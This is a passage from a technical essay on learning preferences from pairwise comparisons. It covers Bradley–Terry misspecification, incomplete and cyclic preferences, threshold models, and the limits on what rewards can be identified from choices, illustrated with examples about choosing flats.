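The method can't handle Dana's cycle, however. No ranking agrees with A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, so the model gives her answers zero probability. Lu and Boutilier say they could adapt many of their ideas to noisy answers, but leave this to future research. Their version explains why people disagree with one another, but handling contradictions within one person's answers still requires repairing the answers or using a model such as Bradley–Terry.

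### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine what the model learns if no set of scores fits the true probabilities. They consider data in which each record contains a context, a preferred response and a rejected response.

They first prove a condition under which the model is right. If, within each context, the data-collection process draws preferred and rejected responses independently of each other, Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the preference probabilities exactly. The score of a response is then

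s = ln(its frequency among preferred responses ÷ its frequency among rejected responses).

Conversely, whenever Bradley–Terry scores fit a set of probabilities, some process with this independence would produce them. The condition is therefore a rough check on whether the model suits the data. For example, the model may not fit if someone creates each preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are closely related.

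They also prove that when the model doesn't fit, training with enough data finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Distance here is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, weighting each pair by its share of the comparisons. The best fit therefore depends on which pairs the program presents, as well as on the agent's preferences.

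Changing how often each pair is compared can even reverse the fitted ranking. Suppose Dana chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 40% of the time. With ten comparisons of each pair, the fitted order is A, B, C. With 100 comparisons of A with C and ten of each other pair, the fitted order is C, B, A. Dana still usually chooses A over B and B over C, but the model now predicts that she will usually choose B over A and C over B.

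More data of the same kind won't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of adding comparisons using artificial preferences, some that fit the model and some that didn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so stable scores don't show that the model fits. A better check is to compare the model's predictions with the observed percentages for each pair, as with the 60% for A over C.

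In a small, informal experiment, a neural network learned to score the items in a list from comparisons by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood. It recovered the right order even when about 10% of the choices were random. When some of the preferences ran in a loop, it still recovered a reasonable approximation of the whole list, but the scores were closer together around the loop.

The result doesn't show whether the agent confuses those items because they have nearly equal utility. If an agent compares every pair equally often, the order of the Bradley–Terry scores depends only on how many times each item wins. Someone who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A gives each item the same number of wins, so the three scores are equal, just as they would be on average for someone who tossed a coin every time. The experiment also used an artificial list instead of human choices. A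 table with one score per item would probably have done as well as the network, whose advantage is that it can use similarities between items to score new ones.

An alternative is to stop requiring a score for each item. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) extends an existing statistical method to learn preferences that violate transitivity. The model can represent loops of preferences, but someone who needs a ranking must still decide how to break them.

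### When the observed pairs are not a random sample

Most data on choices contain many more comparisons of some pairs than of others. A letting site shows a few flats on its first page and hundreds on later pages, so people compare the flats on the first page far more often. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the selection of pairs is independent of the errors in the answers, this imbalance only makes some scores less precise. If the model is wrong, the pairs compared most often can distort the ranking, as the 100 comparisons of A with C did.

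Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, correct for this with *inverse probability weighting*. They assume that a customer considers each item with some probability, and that the probability of observing a comparison between two items is the product of the two items' probabilities. They then weight each comparison by one divided by that product. If customers have a 50% chance of considering each of two famous wines, a comparison between those wines has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. If they have only a 10% chance of considering an obscure wine, a comparison between it and one of the famous wines has a weight of 1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20.

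In Dana's case, giving the 20 comparisons that involve B ten times as much weight as the others would restore the order A, B, C. But weighting can't help with a pair that nobody compares, and it can give a few mistaken answers about a rare pair a large effect. Chen and colleagues add a ridge penalty to keep the estimates stable.

They applied the method to 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online retailer in Taiwan. They grouped the wines by region, grape and price, and modelled each customer's utility using these attributes and similarities between customers. They held back the purchases from one random day of each week and tried to predict which new kinds of wine each customer bought on those days. The ten recommendations for each customer included 9.1% of these purchases on average, compared with 7.6% for a list of the most popular wines. The model's top recommendation was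 correct 4.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the most popular wine.

These gains don't show that the correction works, because Chen and colleagues report no results for the model without it. The improvement could come entirely from personalising the recommendations. The test purchases also came from the same shop, where customers presumably still noticed some wines more than others. A model that perfectly separated taste from visibility might therefore predict those purchases less well.

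A more basic problem is that the data don't record which wines each customer saw. Chen and colleagues assume that a customer prefers every kind of wine she bought to every kind she didn't, so a wine she never noticed counts as one she rejected. They then estimate the probability of observing a pair from how often customers bought one of the two wines but not the other. This estimate mixes visibility with popularity, which the correction needs to separate. A retailer that recorded which wines appeared on each customer's screen could estimate visibility much more directly.

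## Missing preferences, ties and cycles that are not mistakes

Suppose Dana compares flats A and D ten times and chooses each of them five times. The Bradley–Terry model gives the flats equal scores, so a program using it would infer that she finds them equally good. But A has a balcony and D has a garden, and she may be unable to weigh one against the other. If she has to answer anyway, she may pick at random, as she might with a tie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that the resulting reversals make a rational person look irrational under forced choice.

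### The small-improvement test

To tell a tie from a gap, the program can improve one of the flats slightly and ask again. Let A⁺ be flat A with £10 a month off the rent. Dana prefers A⁺ to A. If A and D were equally good, it would follow that

A⁺ ≻ A ~ D, so A⁺ ≻ D.

Suppose an agent has no preference between A and D. If she still has none after A is slightly improved to A⁺, then A and D were not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the best-known example, from Joseph Raz, in which a person can succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and neither career seems better. A slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either, so the two careers can't be equally good.

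The opposite result is less informative. If Dana does prefer A⁺ to D, the flats may have been tied, or she may have preferred D so slightly that £10 was enough to reverse her preference.

She may also have an ordering that she can't see clearly. If she is bad at comparing balconies with gardens but always recognises a lower rent, she will choose A⁺ over A every time and still choose between A⁺ and D almost at random. *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability* (Flanigan and Halstead, 2018) discusses an explanation of this type, based on vagueness. St Paul's Cathedral and the Eiffel Tower might have a true ranking for impressiveness, but "impressive" may be too vague for anyone to know it.

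The test also assumes transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* argues that the test counts against completeness only if we already have a reason to trust transitivity more. Someone who insists that preferences are complete can read Dana's answers as A ~ D and A⁺ ~ D, and conclude that indifference isn't transitive.

Philosophers who accept the test disagree about what it shows. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that the two items can still be comparable, through a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". Boot thinks the argument supports Raz's view that the items are incomparable. A program can store preferences without settling this dispute, because recording a tie would be wrong on both views.

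### Several utility functions for one agent

A set of utility functions can represent gaps that a single function can't. Suppose Dana values flats in one way when she thinks about eating outdoors (u₁) and in another when she thinks about growing vegetables (u₂). Both functions are in pounds a month, after rent:

| Flat | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 200 |
| B | 250 | 150 |
| C | 150 | 120 |
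| D | 240 | 280 |
| E | 240 | 280 |

In a *multi-utility representation*, x ≽ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value as y. If x ≽ y and at least one function gives x a higher value, then x ≻ y. If all the functions give x and y equal values, then x ~ y. If one function gives x the higher value and another gives y the higher value, the pair is unranked. The table is consistent with all four of Dana's original statements and leaves A and D unranked.

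In 1962, Robert Aumann studied utility functions that merely respect an agent's incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the set of all such functions determines the preferences under fairly wide conditions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version for lotteries in 2004. Their result, as stated in *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022), is that preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes can be represented by a set of expected-utility functions exactly when they form a preorder that satisfies independence and continuity. Continuity rules out sudden reversals as probabilities change slightly. With infinitely many outcomes, these conditions are still necessary but generally not sufficient.

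The two functions also measure the size of the gap. A £10 discount raises A's values to 310 and 210, so u₁ still ranks A higher and u₂ still ranks D higher. Dana will prefer A only if its rent falls by at least £80, and she will prefer D only if A's rent rises by at least £60. If A and D were tied, changing A's rent by a penny in either direction would be enough to give her a preference.

Gaps can also disappear when the program includes lotteries. Suppose flat K is worth 260 under u₁ and 230 under u₂, so it is unranked against both A and D. A coin toss between A and D has expected values of 270 and 240, so Dana prefers the toss to K, even though she prefers neither A nor D to K.

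### Storing gaps and acting on them

A program should keep separate records for "not asked", "equally good" and "asked, but can't compare". Dana has never compared F with anything, so asking her about it may help. If she has already failed to rank A and D, and a discount made no difference, another forced answer will probably be arbitrary. The program should also store both utility functions, because averaging them would give A 250 and D 260, wrongly implying that she prefers D.

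If all the functions rank the same flat highest, the program can choose it. Otherwise, it can ask Dana to decide. If it can't ask, it should at least avoid *dominated* flats, meaning those worse than some other available flat. This leaves A, D and E.

*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) turns this rule into a number called a rank, partly because multi-utility representations are hard to compute. The ranks correspond to the layers used earlier to order Dana's flats, with 0 at the top. An outcome is never worse than one with a higher rank number, but it may not be better. For instance, D has a lower rank number than B, although u₁ favours B.

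Danan describes a two-stage rule for groups, which follows unanimous preferences where they exist and otherwise chooses the option with the best worst case. Applied to Dana's two functions, the rule selects D, whose lower value is 240, over A, whose lower value is 200. But the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so adding 100 to every value of u₂ leaves all her preferences unchanged. The rule then selects A.

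Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences. Signing for A could cost Dana up to £80 a month more than the better choice, and signing for D up to £60 more, so the program would sign for D. Minimax regret still needs a common scale for the two functions, which here is money. Whatever rule the program uses, it should record the choice as a fallback. Otherwise, its own decision may later look like evidence that Dana prefers D.

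### Arguments for transitivity

The most famous argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent with cyclic preferences pays to trade in a circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument assumes that the alternatives can be combined with something like money, and that the agent is always willing to pay something for the next swap, whatever has happened before. A stamp collector who pays 10 cents a swap returns to her original stamp after one round of a three-stamp cycle, having lost 30 cents. If she notices this and refuses to pay again, the second assumption fails and her losses stop.

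Davidson's analogy with length doesn't depend on trade. If transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefer", then we misdescribe someone who gives cyclic answers when we say she has irrational preferences. This seems too strict, since the threshold models below use numbers to explain patterns of preference that aren't fully transitive.

A third argument for transitivity is that preferences should guide choice. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the agent prefers another alternative to each one, so none is a best choice. But choosing requires much less than transitivity. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and the agent is indifferent between A and C, transitivity fails, but the agent can still choose A, since it prefers nothing to A. Nobody thinks indifference is irrational, although, like a cycle, it doesn't guide choice.

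### Differences too small to notice

The standard counterexample to transitive indifference uses 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each of the others has one more grain than the cup before it. Someone who likes unsweetened coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

A *threshold model* explains this by requiring a minimum difference in utility before the agent has a preference:

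x ≻ y if and only if u(x) − u(y) > δ.

If each grain lowers utility by 1 and the threshold δ is 50, she prefers the first cup to any cup with more than 50 grains. Her strict preferences are transitive, since two differences above 50 add up to more than 50. The earlier cycle test would still report a contradiction if a program recorded each "I can't tell" as a tie. The program should instead record that the difference is at most her threshold.

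A fixed threshold has testable consequences. If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, the two differences in utility add up to more than 2δ. Swapping x and z doesn't change the total, so at least one of the new differences must also exceed δ:

if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.

We can extend the small-improvement test by adding D⁺, which is flat D with £10 off. Dana prefers A⁺ to A and D⁺ to D, so a fixed threshold implies that she prefers A⁺ to D or D⁺ to A. Her two utility functions imply neither preference. If she has neither, no fixed threshold can explain her indecision. That result would also rule out a model that gives each flat a range of utilities and counts one flat as better only if its whole range is higher.

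A more flexible model allows a different threshold for each pair. Dana could then have a low threshold for comparing two rents on the same flat and a high one for comparing a balcony with a garden. For finitely many alternatives, this model fits any preferences without a strict cycle, so we learn very little from a good fit.

Thresholds on separate criteria can also produce strict cycles. Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" with a device that causes more pain at each setting, from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may advance it by one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. The extra pain from each step is negligible, so he takes the money each time. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and would gladly give it up to return to 0.

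In an example from George Schumm, an agent chooses between three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours seem equally attractive. These scores produce the cycle if she notices only differences greater than 1.5:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
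|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When she compares boxes 1 and 2, she notices that box 1 is ahead by 2 on red, but not that it is behind by 1 on each of the other colours. She would give the same answers every time, so neither repeating the questions nor modelling random errors would remove the cycle. Examples like these show that people can have cyclic preferences without answering carelessly, but not that an agent able to notice and add up every small difference would have them too.

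### Can a money pump exploit incomplete preferences?

An agent can also lose money without having cyclic preferences. Suppose Dana has an offer of A⁺, the discounted version of flat A. She has no preference between A⁺ and D, so she may accept a swap to D. She has no preference between D and A, so she may then accept a swap to A at full rent. She now has an offer of the same flat for £10 a month more.

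This sequence uses the same three comparisons as the small-improvement test. If A and D had been tied, she would have preferred A⁺ to D and refused the first swap.

However, the argument is weaker against gaps than against cycles. The stamp collector strictly prefers every swap, so following her preferences takes her around the cycle. Dana can make both swaps without going against her preferences, but she doesn't prefer to make either, and she can avoid the loss by keeping A⁺. If she knows both offers are coming, she can compare the final results and reject any plan that ends with A, because A⁺ is available and she prefers it to A.

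If she doesn't know what offers are coming, she can follow a rule of never accepting anything worse than an alternative she has already given up. She could then swap A⁺ for D, but would have to refuse to swap D for A. A critic may object that her choice between D and A should depend only on those two flats, not on an offer that has gone. The rule does limit her later choices, but she can follow it without ranking a balcony against a garden.

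She could also avoid the loss by always acting on u₁. Her choices would then look complete even though her preferences are not, so an observer couldn't infer from those choices that her preferences are complete. More generally, *Small amendment arguments* finds that small-improvement arguments and their variants need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

### When a person's own priorities conflict

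*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities for how an automated rule should make decisions, such as who receives a donated kidney. Each priority has a weight and gives a complete ranking of the possible rules. When the person compares two options in a particular case, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. She is indifferent if there is little evidence for either option, and in conflict if there is plenty for both but neither is far enough ahead.

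Suppose the evidence is 0.30 for flat A and 0.28 for flat D, while for two nearly identical flats it is 0.03 and 0.01. If both of the model's thresholds are 0.25, Dana is in conflict about the first pair and indifferent about the second. But the difference in evidence is 0.02 for both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model with the noise level that Flanigan and Si use in their simulations would predict that she chooses the first flat in each pair 55% of the time.

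They prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are exactly the special case in which both thresholds are zero and what each priority favors in one case doesn't depend on the other cases. The second condition fails for many ordinary ideas of fairness. Suppose a rule must allocate two equally valuable goods between Ana and Ben, and someone wants each of them to receive one. If we ask her only who should receive the first good, her answer depends on who will receive the second. Without knowing that, she has equally strong arguments for Ana and Ben, so her concern for equality has no effect on her answer.

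If she also has a slight preference for helping Ana, who is a relative, that preference decides every answer. With 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on family, her ideal rule gives one good to each person and scores 0.95. A program that judges each case separately will infer that Ana should get both, which scores 0.10. Flanigan and Si prove that no amount of data from such comparisons can reveal the weight of a priority whose evidence always balances in this way. Their result applies to questions that leave the other decisions open. If we told her that Ben would receive the second good, she could answer that Ana should have the first.

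A program can also misinterpret evidence that doesn't balance exactly. Someone who wants Ana to receive slightly more than half of the goods may favour her in each separate comparison, even though giving one to each person is the closest match to that ideal. Priorities like this can even produce cycles without any random error.

To study the effect of forced answers, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between recipients with five features. The program assumed Bradley–Terry answers, but the simulated people used a different method whenever they were undecided. The table shows how much utility the learned rule lost, as a share of the range available:

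| Method when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the recipient most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The small average losses partly conceal how badly the program estimated the weights, with errors of 14% to 24% of the maximum possible.

Allowing people to report indecision made learning faster. With moderate thresholds of 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 if the program used these reports and 0.34 if it discarded them. Forced answers that followed Bradley–Terry perfectly gave an error of 0.16. An undecided answer narrows the possible weights because it shows that the evidence on the two sides is close or weak. Forced answers did better only when indecision was extremely common.

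Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference hardly changed the speed of learning, but their answers can still affect what a program should do next. If Dana is indifferent, the program can choose for her, but if she is conflicted, she may want to decide herself.

These gains depend on the simulated people reporting their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "I can't decide" to save effort. They also examined interviews with 20 people about allocating kidneys and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. But the signs included hedging and self-correction, and someone who hedges may still have a clear preference.

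### What vector-valued rewards recover

A reward function can give several numbers instead of one, but whether this preserves conflicts between objectives depends on how the agent combines them. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study lexicographic rewards, in which the first number has absolute priority. These rewards follow from dropping the continuity assumption. The preferences remain complete, so the agent can still compare any two options.

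Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, claim that noisy comparisons can reveal the structure behind several objectives. They assume that a person's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the objectives. They argue that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many comparisons.

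Their proof, however, assumes that each alternative's value on every objective is known. It therefore covers learning how a person trades those objectives against one another, which is much easier than discovering the objectives. If the objectives are unknown, forced choices determine only the combined score. For example, a person who gives equal weight to comfort and safety will make the same choices as someone whose only objective is the average of the two.

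Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow "incomparable" as an answer, alongside ties and preferences in either direction. In their model, the total difference across the objectives makes a preference more likely, and the spread of the differences makes incomparability more likely. The analyst must know the number of objectives in advance. Even with unlimited, suitably varied data, what the answers reveal depends on that number:

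- With one objective, they determine its utility differences.
- With two, they determine the total, but they leave open which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict.
- With three or more, they determine the total but not the individual objectives, except when the objectives never conflict.

Suppose flat A beats flat D by 3 on one of two objectives and loses by 1 on the other. The total is 2, and the differences, 3 and −1, are each 2 away from their average of 1. If A instead won by 2 on the first objective and tied on the second, the total would still be 2 but the spread would be half as large. An agent with these differences and twice the sensitivity to conflict would give the same answers as the first agent, so the program can't determine from the answers whether A is worse than D on the second objective or equal to it.

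Fitting the model is also harder than fitting Bradley–Terry scores. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves as they want for all four answers can guarantee a likelihood with a single peak, so a fitting program may stop at a poor solution. But they show that a plan that maximises the learned total also maximises the true total. An analyst who needs the individual objectives could ask about each one separately, such as which flat is quieter and then which is safer.

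## What comparisons leave undetermined

Asking Dana more questions reduces the effect of her mistakes, but doesn't help the program choose between two explanations that predict the same answers. A quantity is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on the questions and on what the program assumes about the person answering them.

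### From order to size

Even if Dana compared every pair of flats without error, the program would learn only an ordinal utility function, which ranks the flats but doesn't show how much she prefers one to another. The program could measure those differences from her choices between lotteries.

In a *standard gamble*, the program gives her best flat, A, a utility of 1 and her worst, C, a utility of 0. It then offers her B for certain or a chance p of getting A, with C otherwise. Suppose she takes B when p is 0.5, gambles when p is 0.75, and takes B when p is 0.625. Each answer halves the range that contains her point of indifference, so ten answers locate it to within about 0.001. If it turns out to be 0.7, then

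u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

If the same method gives D a utility of 0.9, the program can predict her choices about gambles it never offered her. For example, a coin toss between D and C has an expected utility of 0.45, so she should prefer B.

The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, so her answers can't show whether she cares more about flats than Eli does.

The calculation is wrong if Dana doesn't maximise expected utility. If she treats a 70% chance as though it were 60%, her utility for B is 0.6. Further gambles can reveal this, because some of her answers will violate the independence axiom.

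### From error rates to gaps

Mistakes also carry information about gaps, but only if the program has an accurate model of how people make them. Suppose Dana chooses A over B 80% of the time and A over C 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between A and C is 3.3 times the gap between A and B. Under Thurstone's model, it is 2.8 times as large. More data could help decide between these models, since Bradley–Terry predicts that she will choose B over C 96% of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 93%.

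No amount of data of this kind will help if the error process can differ freely from pair to pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers a model in which

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

The default is a pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with value. If Dana chooses A 80% of the time, the log-odds are 1.39, and all these explanations fit:

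- A is better by 1.39, and she pays full attention.
- A is better by 13.9, and she pays a tenth as much attention.
- B is better by 1, she pays full attention, and a default of 2.39 favours A, perhaps because A comes first on the page.

The paper proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the percentages exactly. If the program assumes there are no defaults, it can work out which flat is better but not by how much. A bigger sample or a more powerful model won't remove this ambiguity, but a different question might, since swapping the flats on the page would expose a default caused by their position.

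*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds a milder ambiguity in a model that gives each response to a prompt an average value and a spread. Doubling every average and spread leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, as does adding a constant to every average. The paper removes the ambiguity with two "anchors", which are probabilities that a response's value exceeds a fixed threshold. For example, if a response's values follow a normal distribution and exceed 0 in 84% of judgments and 1 in 50%, their average and standard deviation are both 1.

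### Rewards for behaviour over time

A program that plans a series of actions needs a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step. The program tries to maximise the total, with each successive step discounted by a further factor of γ. Suppose a program is learning how Dana likes to travel from home to work, and γ is 0.9. If we add 9 to the reward for every step into the station and subtract 10 from the reward for every step out of it, a journey through the station gains 9 on arrival and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 on departure, so its total stays the same.

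This is an example of *potential shaping*. We can give each place s any number Φ(s), here 10 for the station and 0 elsewhere, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The extra terms cancel along the way, so all complete journeys from the same starting point change by the same amount.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions different kinds of comparison cannot distinguish. In the noisy cases below, the answers follow a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the total rewards.

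| What the person compares | What unlimited answers leave open |
|---|---|
| Parts of journeys, with noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Complete journeys, with noise | Potential shaping that changes all totals equally, and rewards for steps that no journey can reach |
| Lotteries over complete journeys, without noise | The same, and the unit of reward |
| Complete journeys, without noise | At least all of the above, and often more |

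Comparing parts of journeys is more informative than comparing whole ones because a trip that stops at the station includes the gain of 9 but not the later loss. Noisy answers are more informative than perfect ones because the error rates show how much the options differ in value, although Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Drago and colleagues note that comparisons also identify rewards better if people judge part of a journey by how far its choices fall short of the best possible ones, instead of by its total reward.

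Potential shaping never changes which plan is best, so it is harmless if we only want a plan. The ambiguity in perfect comparisons can change which plan is best. Suppose the bus always makes Dana slightly late, while the train is on time half the time and very late otherwise. With rewards of 3 for being on time, 2 for slightly late and 0 for very late, the bus is better, with an expected reward of 2 against the train's 1.5. With rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the train is better, by 1.5 to 1. Both reward functions rank the three journeys in the same order, so perfect comparisons of complete journeys can't determine whether she should take the bus or the train.

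A change in the environment can also make a harmless ambiguity serious. If a tram line opens, the earlier comparisons don't constrain the reward for taking it. Inferring rewards from Dana's behaviour is even riskier, because her decision to take the train reveals only its average reward. If the train is equally likely to be punctual or late, rewards of 4 for punctual and −2 for late have the same average as −2 for punctual and 4 for late. If the train becomes reliably punctual, its reward is 4 under the first function and −2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on where a step leads, a reward function learned this way can be essentially arbitrary wherever the outcome probabilities have changed.

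Economists face the same difficulty when they study choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. Knowing one of them helps researchers infer the others. In a study of tennis, for example, researchers could assume that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which helped them infer the server's beliefs.

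*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations that single out one reward function. A normalisation, such as setting the reward for one action to zero, is only a convention unless independent evidence supports it. Predictions about a changed environment may still depend on which convention the analyst chose.

### Preferences and competence

So far, we have assumed that the person pursues what she wants reasonably well, apart from random errors. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. *Figuring out what Alice wants* gives the example of Alice calling in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want Bob's affection and expect to please him by losing.

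Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. Three explanations are always available:

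- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply produces the behaviour.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and it is perfectly rational.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly that, and it is perfectly irrational.

Watching the agent for longer or in more situations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann find that it remains even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

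Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and argue as follows:

1. Running p on R produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three explanations above, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be.
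3. Reversing the sign of the true reward function, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

By this measure, someone who wants a quiet flat and is good at finding one is no simpler than someone who wants a noisy flat but is equally good at avoiding one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the three above. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is less secure, because human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might contain something like real wants and real planning. But the sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

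*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions. If one program assumes Dana wants quiet and another assumes she wants noise, they may predict her behaviour equally well but will choose different flats for her.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned whether the result matters in practice. Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and Russell thinks it would be ridiculous to suggest that he was trying to lose and won by mistake. We can dismiss that suggestion only because we assume that chess champions want to win and are good at chess, and Kasparov's moves alone establish neither. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of them, since people often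 agree about what others want.

The same problem affects direct comparisons, because someone who always names the worse option gives the same answers as someone with the opposite preferences. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a method that learns a reward function together with the reliability of several experts. Reversing both the reward function and the experts' reliability fits the data equally well. The method starts with equal rewards for everything, so a reliable majority of experts pulls it towards the correct reward function, but if most of the experts are unreliable, it can learn the reversed one.

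Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions that might be enough. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We would conclude that the student underestimated the work, not that he wanted to miss the deadline. They considered three assumptions:

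- The person plans in the same way in similar tasks.
- The person's plans are close to the best ones.
- The researcher already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

The first isn't enough alone, because reversing both signs works in every task at once. Combining it with either of the others rules out that reversal. Shah and colleagues then simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence moving around a grid, and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. Learning the bias could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong one. But replacing exact planning with a network's approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained, which may be a limitation of the networks they used.

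*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate both ambiguous rewards and wrong models of behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains. In Dana's case, the program could ask her whether a surprising choice was a mistake. But her reply is also behaviour, so it helps only if the program assumes that she usually knows when she has made a mistake.

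### Hidden context

A sincere and competent person can still give misleading data if her answers depend on something the program doesn't record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*. It might be the identity of the person answering, the day of the week, or the instructions she was following.

They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Some of its responses mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose response A leaves the grant out and response B includes it. For 60% of students, A is better by 1 because B wastes a little of their time. For the other 40%, B is better by 10. On average, B is better by

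0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores A higher, by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Collecting more answers only reduces the uncertainty in this estimate.

No other analysis of these comparisons would reliably recover the average. If B were better by only 1 for the 40%, A would be better on average by 0.2, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general limit on algorithms that learn from comparisons with hidden context.

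They also prove that when the data include every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
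| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, yet B gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count. B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but the program uses a voting rule that nobody chose. Without C in the data, A would come first. The 60% could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization follows the Borda count too.

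The fitted order matches the average if the context affects every alternative in the same way, apart from independent random variation with a well-behaved distribution. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example, where one response matters enormously to a minority.

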